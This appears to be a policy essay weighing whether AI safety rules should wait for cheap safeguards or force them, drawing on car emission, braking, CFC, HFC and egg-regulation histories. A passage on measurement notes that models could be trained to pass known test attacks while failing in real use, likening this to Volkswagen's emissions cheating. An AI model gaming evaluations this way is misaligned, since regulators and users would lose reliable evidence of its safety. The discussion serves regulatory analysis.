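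The Alliance for Automotive Innovation sued in January 2025. In *Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation’s Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), it insists that the lawsuit is not opposition to automatic emergency braking, which the industry had spent more than $1 billion developing. This is believable because its members were already installing the technology. They objected to a test that the regulator controlled and that, by the Alliance's account, only one tested vehicle had passed.

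NHTSA and the Alliance drew opposite conclusions from the same test. NHTSA pointed out that the successful car sold for less than the average price and that its makers had not designed it to meet the rule. The Alliance answered that even this car did not pass every run of the hardest test. The share of vehicles that avoided a stationary target at 43 miles per hour in every run rose from 10% for 2023 models to 56% for 2024 models, but the rule also covers higher speeds and pedestrians in the dark.

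A court paused the case in February 2025, after the new administration asked for time to review the rule, and it was still on hold in April 2026, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026). On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for large carmakers to September 2031. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, explains that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected" and that 2025 models still struggled at high speed and in low light. Despite the headline, the extension is a proposal open to public comment, and the 2029 deadline stands until the agency finalises the change.

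Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary because 90% of new cars already have some form of automatic emergency braking. That figure doesn't show the delay is unnecessary, since having a system is much easier than passing the rule's test.

The carmakers' promise to install automatic braking made the systems better and more common, and NHTSA then cited the maturity of the technology as a reason to require more. The industry fought the additional requirement. AI developers who voluntarily adopt cheap filters could likewise face stricter requirements later, and a bill requiring a filter that stops every attack in the regulator's test would meet much more resistance than a bill that only requires a filter.

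### Refrigerants and eggs

Companies have sometimes supported regulation of their own industry. In December 2020 Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which cuts US production and imports of HFCs by 85% by 2036. HFCs are refrigerants that warm the climate, and companies had adopted them to replace CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. The main trade association for air conditioner makers supported the law, as did the chemical companies Honeywell and Chemours.

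HFC replacements were expensive. Honeywell and Chemours held patents on a leading substitute, which sold for several times the price of the HFC it replaced in car air conditioners. They had already invested in it, and they were losing HFC sales to cheaper Chinese imports. The law gave them a market for the substitute, and their customers paid much of the cost. Manufacturers also wanted one national timetable instead of different state ones. Patents had led toolmakers to oppose a rule, but they led the chemical companies to support one because this time the companies with political influence owned the patents.

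Karnofsky recommends the campaign against caging hens as a model for AI. Campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs, and most agreed quickly. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described ten protesters turning up and a company giving in to avoid bad publicity. He said this works only because some measures are cheap for the companies and still help the animals. He thinks that in government, by contrast, opponents fight over every line of a law.

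He estimated that "like 50%, maybe more" of companies kept their promises, and said that campaigners return with more protests when a company breaks its promise. Open Philanthropy, which he used to run, paid for much of this work, so he was judging his own program. If he is right, up to half of the promised change did not happen on time, and a law might have secured it.

Egg farmers also had to pay for the new barns, even though other companies had made the promises. Those companies, such as grocers, could pass the higher price of eggs on to shoppers. A frontier developer that promises to run a filter is more like the farmer, since it pays for the filter itself.

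Cage-free laws came both before and after companies' promises, so the order of events does not show that promises lead to laws. California voters restricted cages in 2008, before most of the promises, which came in 2015 and 2016. Massachusetts voters banned the sale of eggs from caged hens in 2016, California voters did so in 2018, and several other states followed. The promises may have made the later laws easier to pass by creating a market for cage-free eggs. Early laws may equally have made the promises easier to give, because farmers supplying California had to change anyway.

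Other industries can block a rule even when the industry it targets supports it. In 2011 the main trade group for egg farmers agreed with the Humane Society, its long-standing opponent, to support a federal law setting national standards for larger cages. The farmers preferred one standard to a patchwork of state laws. The bill would have cost cattle and pig farmers nothing, but groups representing them fought it because they feared that Congress would regulate their farms next, and it never passed.

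### Firms' costs and lobbying on the 2009 climate bill

Individual cases can't show how common each motive is. Researchers have better data on the American Clean Energy and Security Act (the Waxman–Markey bill), which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. The House passed it in June 2009, but it stalled in the Senate.

Amanda Kennard's explanation for why some companies supported it starts from competition. A rule raises everyone's costs, but it raises some companies' costs more, and customers then move to the others. Kennard, in *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020), models two companies selling the same product. If the rule adds *a* to company A's cost per unit and *b* to company B's, A sells

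*q* = (*m* − 2*a* + *b*) / 3

units, where *m* is the gap between the highest price any customer would pay and the cost per unit before the rule. A therefore sells more with the rule than without it when *b* is more than twice *a*, and its profit, which is *q* squared in this model, rises too. If the gap between the two costs is smaller, the rule hurts both companies.

An invented example with *m* set to 30 shows what cheaper safety methods could do.

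| Cost that the rule adds per unit | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 100 | 100 |
| A pays 1, B pays 3 | 107 | 69 |
| A pays 1, B pays 1.5 | 97 | 87 |
| A pays 0.5, B pays 1.5 | 103 | 84 |

In the second row, A supports the rule and B fights it. A funder might then halve the cost for B alone, perhaps by publishing a method that A already has. B's loss would shrink from 31 to 13, giving it less reason to fight, but A would lose 3 instead of gaining 7 and would stop supporting the rule. Kennard proves that lowering the laggard's costs can lead to a weaker rule. If the cost falls by the same proportion for both, as in the last row, A still has reason to support the rule.

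Kennard tested the idea on publicly traded US companies. A company counted as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. To estimate what the bill would cost a company's competitors, Kennard measured the share of them in areas that relied heavily on coal power, and separately the share in areas with coal reserves. The two analyses covered 2,722 and 531 companies. When competitors' expected costs were one standard deviation above average, a company was about 70% more likely than the typical company to lobby in favor. Whether the company itself was in a high-cost area made little difference. The result is a correlation, and location is only a rough stand-in for cost, but the finding suggests that companies care more about how their costs compare with their rivals' than about the size of their own costs.

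Kennard's examples fit this pattern. Alcoa, which made most of its aluminum with hydroelectric power, backed the bill, while its coal-dependent rival Noranda opposed it. In Colorado, the utility Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement in 2004, found that it hurt competitors with older plants more, and supported a stricter one in 2007.

Meng and Rode (2019), in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, studied how much lobbying affected the Waxman-Markey climate bill. In 2009 and 2010, traders could bet on whether the bill would pass. Meng and Rode checked whether each company's share price rose or fell when the odds of passage rose, which showed whether investors expected the company to gain or lose from the bill (emLab, *Political lobbying and climate policy*). They then compared these expectations with records of lobbying spending.

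Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the Waxman–Markey climate bill. The expected winners spent more than the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective, and lobbying overall lowered the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, a University of Chicago summary. Meng and Rode calculated this drop with a mathematical model of lobbying, so it depends on the model's assumptions. They suggest that giving free permits to carefully chosen companies could have improved the bill's chances.

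Together, the two studies support part of the argument for cheaper methods. If the losers' lobbying has more influence, reducing their losses may be worth losing some supporters. This would work best if the savings went to the companies most harmed by the rule, since cutting costs for companies that already support it would do little to reduce opposition.

Genovese (2019) found that the cost of cutting pollution rarely determines an industry's position on climate agreements by itself, but matters more for industries exposed to trade. An AI developer could similarly accept a small cost if its foreign rivals also had to pay it, but fight the same cost if they did not.

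### DNA synthesis screening

One cheap measure against AI-assisted biological attacks is to screen DNA orders, which doesn't involve AI models. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Someone who planned an attack with a chatbot's help might still need to order the DNA. Free screening software exists, and a group of large manufacturers has screened orders voluntarily since 2009.

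By mid-2026, US law still did not require gene synthesis screening. A 2024 federal policy would have made researchers with government funding buy only from companies that screen, but in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. Congress did not pass the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, a 2023 bill to require screening.

Kennard's model predicts that manufacturers who already screen would welcome a screening law, since it would impose costs only on competitors who don't. If so, company opposition is probably not what has kept the law from passing. A cheap measure can also fail because few voters have heard of it, no disaster has pushed legislators to act, and no legislator has made it a priority. Making screening cheaper would do little to change any of these.

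### When low cost ended resistance

The cases differ in what the companies would have paid and in what they were arguing about.

| Case | Extra cost | Main source of dispute | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front lap belts | Almost none, since carmakers already fitted them | Little | Required from 1968 |
| Airbags or automatic belts | About $100 a car in 1981 | Cost, design and buyers' wishes | Airbags required from 1997 |
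| Table saw brake | Several hundred dollars a saw | Price and a rival's patents | Withdrawn in 2025 |
| Emergency braking | $23 a car, or $200 to $4,200 according to carmakers | The test that cars must pass | Issued in 2024, deadline may move to 2031 |
| HFC phase-down | Dearer refrigerants, sold by some of the law's supporters | Whether states could go further | Passed in 2020 |
| DNA screening | Small | No major public fight | Not required by mid-2026 |

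Companies accepted a rule when it required what they already did, as with front lap belts, or when they expected it to give them an advantage over competitors, as with refrigerants. They kept fighting when a competitor owned the fix or when the regulator demanded better performance than they had chosen to provide. Low cost helped when the rule matched what companies already did, but it was neither necessary nor enough in the other situations.

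An adviser drafting an AI bill should therefore ask who owns the cheapest way to comply, which companies would gain an advantage over their rivals, and how often today's best systems would pass the proposed test. If only one system passes, as happened with braking, developers can use that as an argument against the bill even if compliance is cheap.

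## Choosing between waiting for cheap methods and forcing them by law

A legislator who wants AI developers to do more has to decide when to act. If cheaper methods make regulation easier to pass and enforce, one option is to wait until a safeguard is cheap and then require it. The alternative is a technology-forcing rule, which sets a standard that no affordable method yet meets and gives industry a deadline for developing one. Supporters of such a rule hope that the price will fall after it passes.

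The National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006), a report by American scientific advisers, adds to this definition the condition that the technology must already have worked in an experiment or a pilot project. Filters that block requests for help with weapons meet that condition, but a method for proving that a very capable model has no hidden aims would not, and a deadline for inventing one would be much riskier.

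### What happened when California waited

In the 1950s a Los Angeles County official wanted to require pollution controls on cars. The county's lawyer advised that such a rule would be void until a satisfactory device was on the market. California followed the same principle in a 1960 law, which made exhaust controls compulsory only after the state had approved at least two workable, affordable devices.

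Independent companies built the devices, and in 1964 the state approved four, so the requirement took effect for 1966 models. In August 1964 the carmakers announced that they would meet the standard by modifying their engines, according to a course timeline from MIT OpenCourseWare. They used none of the four devices. Many of the independent developers then left the field, saying that California's process was too unreliable to justify the investment, according to the Air & Waste Management Association (2009).

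The rule did put pollution controls on cars, but outside inventors also learned from it that they could prove a device worked and still sell none. Federal rules of the 1960s likewise required only what was already feasible. In 1967 the federal health secretary told Congress that the technology had "tended to meander along" until some regulation pulled it forward. Two years later the Justice Department sued the four largest carmakers, alleging that they had conspired to delay pollution controls.

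### The 1970 Clean Air Act

On December 31, 1970, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to set emission limits that no existing car could meet, rather than wait for the technology. The law required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburned fuel) from 1975 models, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides a year later. A car without controls emitted about 87 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, and the new limit was 3.4. Lee Iacocca, then a senior Ford executive, warned of "irreparable damage to the American economy".

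Congress let carmakers ask the EPA to suspend the 1975 limits for one year, but they had to show that they had tried in good faith to meet them and that no effective technology was available.

The best candidate was the catalytic converter, an exhaust canister that uses metals such as platinum to help burn off pollutants. Five carmakers applied for a suspension in spring 1972. By then, the industry and its suppliers had tested 500 vehicles, and only one had met the limits, according to the later federal appeals court ruling in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (D.C. Circuit, 1973). None had run for 50,000 miles, the distance over which cars had to stay clean. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, still refused the suspension, predicting that carmakers could improve their systems in time.

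Four of the companies sued, and in February 1973 the court told Ruckelshaus to reconsider. It reasoned that wrongly refusing a suspension, which might shut down factories, was worse than wrongly granting one, which would mean a year of dirtier air.

Test results had improved by then. Three of six General Motors cars had met the limits after 50,000 miles, and Ruckelshaus judged that models making up 66% of sales would almost certainly pass. He still saw a danger in putting an untried part on ten million cars at once. Carmakers had a motive to predict production problems, but two suppliers that stood to profit from an early start predicted them too.

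Ruckelshaus granted the one-year delay on April 11, 1973, but set interim limits for California strict enough to require catalytic converters there (Senate Committee on Public Works, *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency*, 1973). California bought about a tenth of the country's new cars, so every manufacturer would learn to mass-produce the converters before using them nationwide.

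About 81% of new American cars in the 1975 model year had catalysts, up from none the year before, even though Ruckelshaus had expected that most models outside California wouldn't need them. One likely reason is that the older controls worked by adjusting the engine, which made cars drive worse and burn more fuel, while a catalyst cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine.

In 1977 Congress postponed the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxide limits to 1981, and it loosened the nitrogen oxide limit from 0.4 to 1.0 grams per mile. The delays did less damage than it might seem, because carmakers had already committed to factories and tools for 1975 catalysts by the time Ruckelshaus agreed to postpone the limits. *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, by Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues, finds that new American cars' emissions per mile have fallen by more than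 99% since standards began in 1967.

The cost figures are harder to compare. In 1973 the EPA accepted a forecast that the controls on a 1975 car with a catalyst would cost about $160 more than those on a 1973 car, including $57 for the catalyst itself. A 1990 EPA study put the cost of the full 90% cut in emissions at $746 a car. The gap doesn't necessarily mean the forecast was wrong. The later figure is measured against cars built before 1970 and includes the more advanced catalysts and electronics that carmakers adopted around 1981 to control nitrogen oxides as well. Inflation probably explains part of the gap too. The early figure, cited alone, leaves out part of the cost of the full cut.

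### Did the deadline cause the inventions?

Patent counts fit the idea that strict rules prompt invention. Lee, Hounshell and Veloso (2007), in *Innovation and Technology Policy*, counted 2,108 American patents on car emission controls and 6,357 on car safety, all applied for between 1968 and 1998. Inventors applied for noticeably more of both kinds in the 1970s and 1990s, when regulators were tightening the rules, than in the 1980s, when regulators were not. This is rough evidence, because a patent count gives equal weight to trivial and important inventions, and other things changed between those decades.

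Research on power stations supports the same conclusion. *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* (Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell, 2005) studied equipment that removes sulfur dioxide from smoke and concluded that regulation, and the expectation of it, did more to prompt invention than public research spending did. If AI safety works the same way, a funder may achieve more by making a future requirement believable than by paying engineers to make a method cheaper.

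However, inventing a device doesn't guarantee that carmakers will sell it. Regulators also tried to force airbags on carmakers from 1969, and airbag patents followed, but General Motors sold only about 10,000 cars with airbags between 1974 and 1976 and then gave up. The economists David Gerard and Lester Lave studied the catalyst in *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005) and compared it with the airbag in *Experiments in technology forcing* (2007). They attribute the different results to how each agency carried out its rule. The EPA needed an act of Congress to grant long delays, while the car safety regulator could postpone its own standards, so carmakers had more reason to believe the EPA would keep its deadline.

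Lee and his co-authors think this explanation leaves out the technology itself, since carmakers and parts suppliers had to develop these systems together, which is harder for some systems than for others. Both explanations may be right. The drafters of an AI bill can address the first by including a limit on how long anyone may postpone the deadline.

### CFCs: the law and the substitutes

CFCs were chemicals used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. Their history is often told in the wrong order, with industry accepting a ban once it had a cheap replacement.

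| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1974 | Two chemists propose that CFCs destroy the ozone layer |
| 1975 | Johnson Wax announces that it will stop using CFCs in its sprays, and other companies follow |
| 1978 | The United States bans CFCs in most sprays |
| 1980 | The EPA proposes limits on other uses, and DuPont, the largest producer, helps to organize opposition |
| Early 1980s | Scientists lower their estimates of ozone loss, and DuPont stops funding research on substitutes |
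| 1985 | British scientists report a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica |
| September 1986 | DuPont supports international limits on production |
| September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol, which halves production by 2000 |
| March 1988 | DuPont backs a complete phase-out, with substitutes for key uses at least five years away |

Spray cans fit the argument for cheap methods. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps that cost less than CFCs, and large companies had started to switch before the ban.

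In refrigeration, waiting for cheap substitutes for CFCs would have meant waiting for research that nobody was paying for. By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had identified possible replacements, but all were too toxic or too expensive. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how DuPont dropped the research once the threat of regulation faded, because customers would not pay more while they could still buy CFCs. Richard Heckert, a senior DuPont executive, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete".

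DuPont began to support a global limit on CFCs while the substitutes were still expensive, partly because of their high price. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the substitutes were expected to sell for five to ten times as much as the two main CFCs, which earned DuPont little. A global limit would create customers for the substitutes, and those customers had little reason to resist because the chemical was a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont also had scientific grounds, because its own researchers had concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would significantly deplete ozone.

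Forecasts of what the CFC limits would cost erred in both directions. Hammitt (2000), *Are The Costs of Proposed Environmental Regulations Overestimated?*, compared them with the prices buyers later paid. Estimates from May 1986 were much too high for the two main CFCs and slightly too low for a third. Estimates from August 1988, after governments had signed the protocol, were too low. Harrington and colleagues also found a mixed record across other rules, so an adviser should not assume that a forced method will turn out cheaper than forecast.

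The protocol has since halted 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). It succeeded partly because governments acted when a technical solution was close but had no market yet.

### California's electric cars

Trying to force cheap methods by law can also fail. In 1990 California told the largest carmakers that 2% of the cars they offered for sale in the state in 1998 had to produce no exhaust, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. In practice that meant battery-powered cars. General Motors brought out the EV1, whose early versions could travel roughly 70 to 100 miles on a charge, and leased about 1,100 of them. In 1996 the state dropped the 1998 and 2001 targets, and it later let carmakers meet much of the 2003 target with other kinds of car.

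Engineers could build a car without exhaust, but the rule also depended on drivers wanting one. Wallace, in *Driving Technology*, uses the case as an example of policymakers who could not distinguish forcing a technology from forcing its commercialization. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, carmakers could keep selling the same kind of car with an extra part that drivers hardly noticed.

Electric cars reached a mass market about two decades later, largely because of lithium-ion batteries, which had first become cheap in laptops and phones. California's revised rule also helped, because Tesla earned money by selling its surplus credits to other carmakers. The state had pushed carmakers in the right direction, but its original deadline was too early for the batteries available.

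An AI rule would face the same difficulty if it required a safeguard that customers noticed and disliked. Safety training that erases a model's gains in reasoning, as one method tested by Huang and colleagues did, resembles the EV1, while a filter that wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests is more like the catalyst.

### Would a deadline work for AI?

The Clean Air Act had a standard that anyone could measure, a penalty that companies believed would be enforced, suppliers competing to provide a way to meet the standard, and a limited option to postpone compliance. Each of these would be harder to achieve in AI regulation.

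Measurement is the largest obstacle. A technician can run a car on rollers and weigh what comes out of the exhaust. The nearest equivalent for an AI filter is the share of attacks that get through, which depends on who attacks and for how long. If a law specified a list of test attacks, developers would have a reason to train their filters against those attacks in particular. Volkswagen did something similar with emissions tests. In 2015 the EPA revealed that the company had programmed its diesel cars to recognize an official test and turn on their full pollution controls only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

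Volkswagen cheated deliberately, but an AI developer could unintentionally build a product that passes its tests and fails in use, because training a model until it passes a test may teach it little beyond how to pass that test. Regulators can reduce the problem by keeping the attacks used in the tests secret and changing them every year. Companies would then complain, with some justification, that they cannot know in advance whether they comply.

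A penalty has to be large enough to change what companies do, but not so severe that regulators or courts are unwilling to impose it. Carmakers could not legally sell a model that had failed certification, but the court hesitated to apply this ban to an industry that supported 28% of the American workforce outside farming. SB 315's $1 million fine for a first violation is too small to push a company to develop a filter costing $20 million a year. A fine for each day that a company runs a model without the required safeguard would fall between the two in severity.

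Lee, Veloso and colleagues (2010) found in *Forcing technological change* that parts suppliers were important sources of innovation in the 1970s, before carmakers gradually took the lead. Suppliers also told the EPA things that carmakers would not. In AI, the developers themselves build many of the best safeguards. An outside company can sell a filter that reads text, but a probe needs access to the model's internal activity, which developers of closed models seldom share. A regulator would therefore get most of its information about whether a standard is achievable from the companies it regulates.

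The carmakers had settled the 1969 conspiracy case by agreeing not to share research on emission controls, which left the EPA with what Vinsel, in *Establishing the State of the Art*, calls an information vacuum. An AI law could avoid this problem by stating that competition law allows developers to share safety research and by requiring them to give the regulator their test results.

Postponement also works differently for AI than for cars. Pollution adds up across cars, so catalysts on 81% of new cars brought most of the benefit. A person who wants help with a weapon will look for a model without a filter, so safeguards on 81% of models may prevent little misuse. Legislators can still phase in a rule by type of danger, for instance by requiring filters for biological weapons first and other subjects later, as long as the first stage covers every model capable enough to help someone make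 such a weapon.

Under these tests, a deadline is much easier to justify for narrow safeguards that have already worked in trials, such as filters against weapons requests or the removal of dangerous documents from training data, than for making a model "safe" in general.

### Automatability triggers

A third option is to pass a law now that takes effect only when AI tools can do most of the compliance work cheaply. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, call such a clause an automatability trigger. The two legal scholars generally disagree about how much to regulate AI, and they see the trigger as a bargain in which people who want regulation accept a delay and people who oppose it commit now to a future rule.

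Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain models without permission. It would cover a model trained with more than $10 million of computing if the model raised an untrained person's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50%, or halved the cost, compared with using the internet alone. Human experts now do much of the work of checking for this, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The law would therefore start one month after the US Secretary of Commerce found that an automated system existed that:

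- could tell whether the law covered a given model, wrongly including no more than 1% and wrongly missing no more than 1%;
- was available to every affected company on fair terms, for at most $10,000 per model; and
- produced a summary that a person could easily check.

O'Keefe and Frazier offer these numbers as placeholders, but the 1% limit shows how hard such a clause is to write. To show with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the test would have to catch every one of about 300 models known to be dangerous. Nobody has such a collection, and building one would create the danger that the law is meant to prevent. A drafter could accept a higher error rate or count many variants of a few models, but either choice would weaken the evidence. O'Keefe and Frazier also point out that a malicious developer could use the automated test to train a model to engineer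 pathogens.

The Secretary of Commerce decides when the trigger has fired. *AI Will Automate Compliance. How Can AI Policy Capitalize?*, a shorter Lawfare article on the same proposal, concedes that nothing in the sample text forces the Secretary to decide. An administration that opposed regulation could do nothing. Drafters could let anyone petition for a finding, set a deadline for the answer and allow an appeal to the courts. The Clean Air Act let carmakers request a suspension and gave the EPA 60 days to rule on the request.

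#### Which work AI could take over

O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over many tasks that people do at a computer, including attacking a model to find its weaknesses, running evaluations, compiling transparency reports and watching for incidents. Physical security at a data center would still need people, as would any duty the law assigns to human testers. AI also cannot shorten a mandatory waiting period, such as six months before a company may publish a model's parameters, though O'Keefe has suggested AI might let people learn as much in three months as they now do in six.

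A trigger therefore suits some duties better than others. In SB 315, it could apply to the transparency reports but would be harder to apply to the yearly audit, because the audit is meant to make someone independent of the company responsible for the judgment.

Automated compliance also brings back the problem of companies that aim only to pass the test. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein raised it with O'Keefe and Frazier in the podcast *Can AI Make AI Regulation Cheaper?* (2026). Frazier answered that companies would have no incentive to change their behavior to suit the tool, because it would only do their paperwork and bring them no reward. This answer is reasonable for reports, but it fails for a test that decides whether a company may release a model, since passing is then worth a great deal. Their paper also proposes rewards, such as fewer inspections for companies that use an approved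 tool, or a presumption that they have obeyed the law.

#### Rules that arrive too late

O'Keefe and Frazier accept that a trigger could delay a rule until after the harm, if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools that make compliance cheap. They reply that an AI too weak to automate compliance is probably also less dangerous, at least where the danger grows with general ability. This is plausible when compliance means writing reports, but weaker for their own example of a test that is 99% accurate and costs $10,000, because a model might help someone make a pathogen well before anyone had built such a test.

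O'Keefe and Frazier think that a trigger, which delays a law until a tool for complying with it exists, would encourage companies to build such tools by promising them a market. But that market wouldn't open until the law took effect, and the developers best placed to build the tool are the ones the law would bind, so they may have a reason to hold back. California's 1960 law had the same structure, and its independent inventors ended up without customers. One remedy O'Keefe and Frazier list is an advance market commitment, a binding promise to buy a product if someone develops it to a set standard. A research funder could make that promise without waiting for a legislature.

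### Start dates written into the law

A legislature can also delay a duty by setting a start date, so that no official has to determine that the methods have become cheap. The audits in SB 315 start about 18 months after the governor signed it, which gives auditors time to hire staff and work out methods, knowing that they will have customers.

The drawback is that nobody knows the right date. AI may advance faster than legislators expected, or the audit methods may not be ready. Legislators and regulators can also move a date under pressure, as the regulator has proposed for automatic emergency braking.

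The Clean Air Act set a fixed date and allowed a limited suspension, so the standard applied unless companies showed that no technology was available. Under an automatability trigger, the rule takes effect only if its supporters show that a cheap tool exists. When the evidence is unclear, only the first design produces a rule.

A bill can combine the two approaches. It could make a duty take effect one month after an official finds that an adequate tool exists or on January 1, 2029, whichever comes first. A cheap tool would then bring the duty into force sooner, but the lack of one could not delay it past that date.

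### Comparing the options in a two-period example

Suppose a legislature is thinking of requiring a safeguard in two periods of equal length, and that no company would use it otherwise. All the figures here are invented:

- In the first period the safeguard costs the industry $100 million.
- Without it, each period brings a 1% chance of an incident that does $10 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $100 million.
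- The safeguard prevents 80% of that harm, which leaves $20 million.
- If the law forces companies to use it at once, its price falls to $20 million in the second period.

Forcing cheaper methods by law costs $100 million plus $20 million for the safeguard. It also leaves $20 million of expected harm in each of the two periods, for a total of $160 million. The total for waiting depends on whether the safeguard's price falls without a law. The table compares a fall to $20 million with a fall to only $60 million, and includes a trigger that takes effect if the price drops below $50 million.

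| Total cost and expected harm, in millions of dollars (illustration) | Price falls to 20 without a law | Price falls only to 60 without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Force the safeguard now | 160 | 160 |
| Wait, then require it in the second period | 140 | 180 |
| Trigger at a price of 50 | 140 | 200 |
| Trigger at 50, with a fixed start in the second period | 140 | 180 |

Waiting is better if engineers would make the safeguard cheap anyway, and forcing is better if they would do so only under a legal requirement. The plain trigger does worst in the second case because the safeguard never becomes cheap enough to set it off.

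These results also assume that the later legislature passes the law as promised. If the price falls to $20 million but the law has only a chance *q* of passing in the second period, waiting has an expected total of 200 − 60*q* and is better than forcing only if *q* is above two-thirds. The trigger with a fixed start date avoids most of that risk, because legislators have already voted for the rule and opponents would have to repeal it.

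The chance of an incident matters most. Let *p* be that chance in each period, *D* the damage, *s* the share of harm that the safeguard prevents, *C* its price in the first period, and *L* the amount by which forcing lowers its price in the second. Forcing is better than waiting when

*s* × *p* × *D* > *C* − *L*

If *L* is zero, forcing is better only when *p* is above 1.25%. If forcing saves $40 million in the second period, the threshold falls to 0.75%. The dispute over whether laws make methods cheap therefore affects the choice only when *p*, the chance of an incident, is between those two figures. Waiting is better either way at 0.1%, and forcing is better either way at 5%. Estimates of the chance of a rare disaster can differ by a factor of ten, so two advisers who agree about every cost may still disagree about whether to force cheap methods or wait for them.

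The safeguard's real effect matters nearly as much. If companies learn to pass the test and the safeguard prevents only 40% of the harm, the upper threshold doubles to 2.5%. Before voting to require a method, a legislator should therefore ask for evidence that it works against attackers who have not seen the test.

For *L*, the evidence differs between methods. Anthropic cut the computing cost of its filters from about 24% to about 1% with no law requiring them, so waiting may bring cheaper filters anyway. But DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when it no longer expected a law. A developer that already runs a filter on every request has its own reasons to make it cheaper. It has much less reason to cut the cost of a safeguard it does not use, so a believable deadline is more likely to make those safeguards cheaper.

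## Deciding whether a method that pays for itself still needs a law

Some safety methods may improve the product or save money by more than the developer spends on them. The objection that safety costs too much does not apply to these "negative-cost" methods. For example, if a developer spends $5 million a year on catching invented facts in its model's answers, and this keeps customers worth $8 million who would otherwise have left, the method costs minus $3 million. A related term, "alignment windfall", means an investment that a company expects to help align much more capable AI and also to raise its profits within about a year.

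Methods that pay for themselves are attractive because companies racing each other would adopt them whether or not they cared about safety. *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI*, a 2025 post by the company AE Studio, compares them to solar power, whose price fell from $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. AE Studio wants governments to offer computing credits, grants or preference in contracts to companies that use the best alignment methods, without penalizing the rest. The comparison supports public spending more than it supports leaving the matter to the market, because the post credits policy support for part of solar's fall in price.

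The post lists ten studies as evidence, but several stretch the definition. One trains models to criticize wrong solutions to math problems, which makes them better at math, and another has a model evolve better answers to planning tasks. Neither result shows that a model has become less dangerous. A third averages a model's parameters from before and after alignment training, which makes the tax smaller but not negative. If every technique that makes a model more accurate counts as a safety method, negative-cost methods are common and the term is of no use to a legislator.

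### Training on human feedback

The best example is training on human feedback, which nearly every leading developer now uses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Forty contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those examples. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model learned to predict the rankings. The team then trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

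The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3, so OpenAI could improve its product far more cheaply this way than by building a larger model.

The method at first made the new model worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues removed most of this loss by mixing in more of the kind of training GPT-3 had received, though the model still lagged on translation and two reading tests.

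The safety gains were uneven. InstructGPT made up facts in 21% of its answers on tasks where it should have used only the text it was given, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3. That advantage disappeared without the instruction, and when asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 because it was better at following instructions, including harmful ones.

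Later studies found that how much capability a model loses in alignment training depends on what the training rewards. *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) reported that one reward design was followed by a drop of about 12.3 percentage points on a collection of language tasks, and that using different rewards for different kinds of request reduced such losses. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its alignment training made large models more capable, but the refusal training that Huang and colleagues tested made a reasoning model less accurate. Training on human feedback was profitable because most of it taught models to be useful.

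### Objections to calling such methods free

Critics argue that safety methods that pay for themselves speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Training on human feedback made chatbots pleasant enough to sell, and the sales helped pay for more capable models. Supporters reply that companies will pursue more capable models anyway, so it is better if the techniques they adopt also make models safer. Who is right depends on whether developers would soon have made the same commercial gain from a technique with no safety benefit. If so, the safer technique did little to speed up the development of dangerous AI.

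Customers also pay only for fixes to failures they notice. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of a cleaning robot that occasionally kills babies, which nobody could sell at a profit. Research that fixes this fault allows the robot to be sold, along with any dangers its buyers cannot see. Someone using a language model will complain about an invented quotation but is unlikely to discover that the model would help a stranger engineer a pathogen.

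The most important objection for legislation is that the safe and unsafe versions of a technique can be almost identical. A developer can ask its raters to reward answers that are helpful and harmless, or only helpful. Suppose, with invented figures, that training for helpfulness alone adds $50 million to a product's yearly value, and training for both adds $48 million. The safer version pays for itself compared with no training, but it costs the developer $2 million a year compared with training for helpfulness alone.

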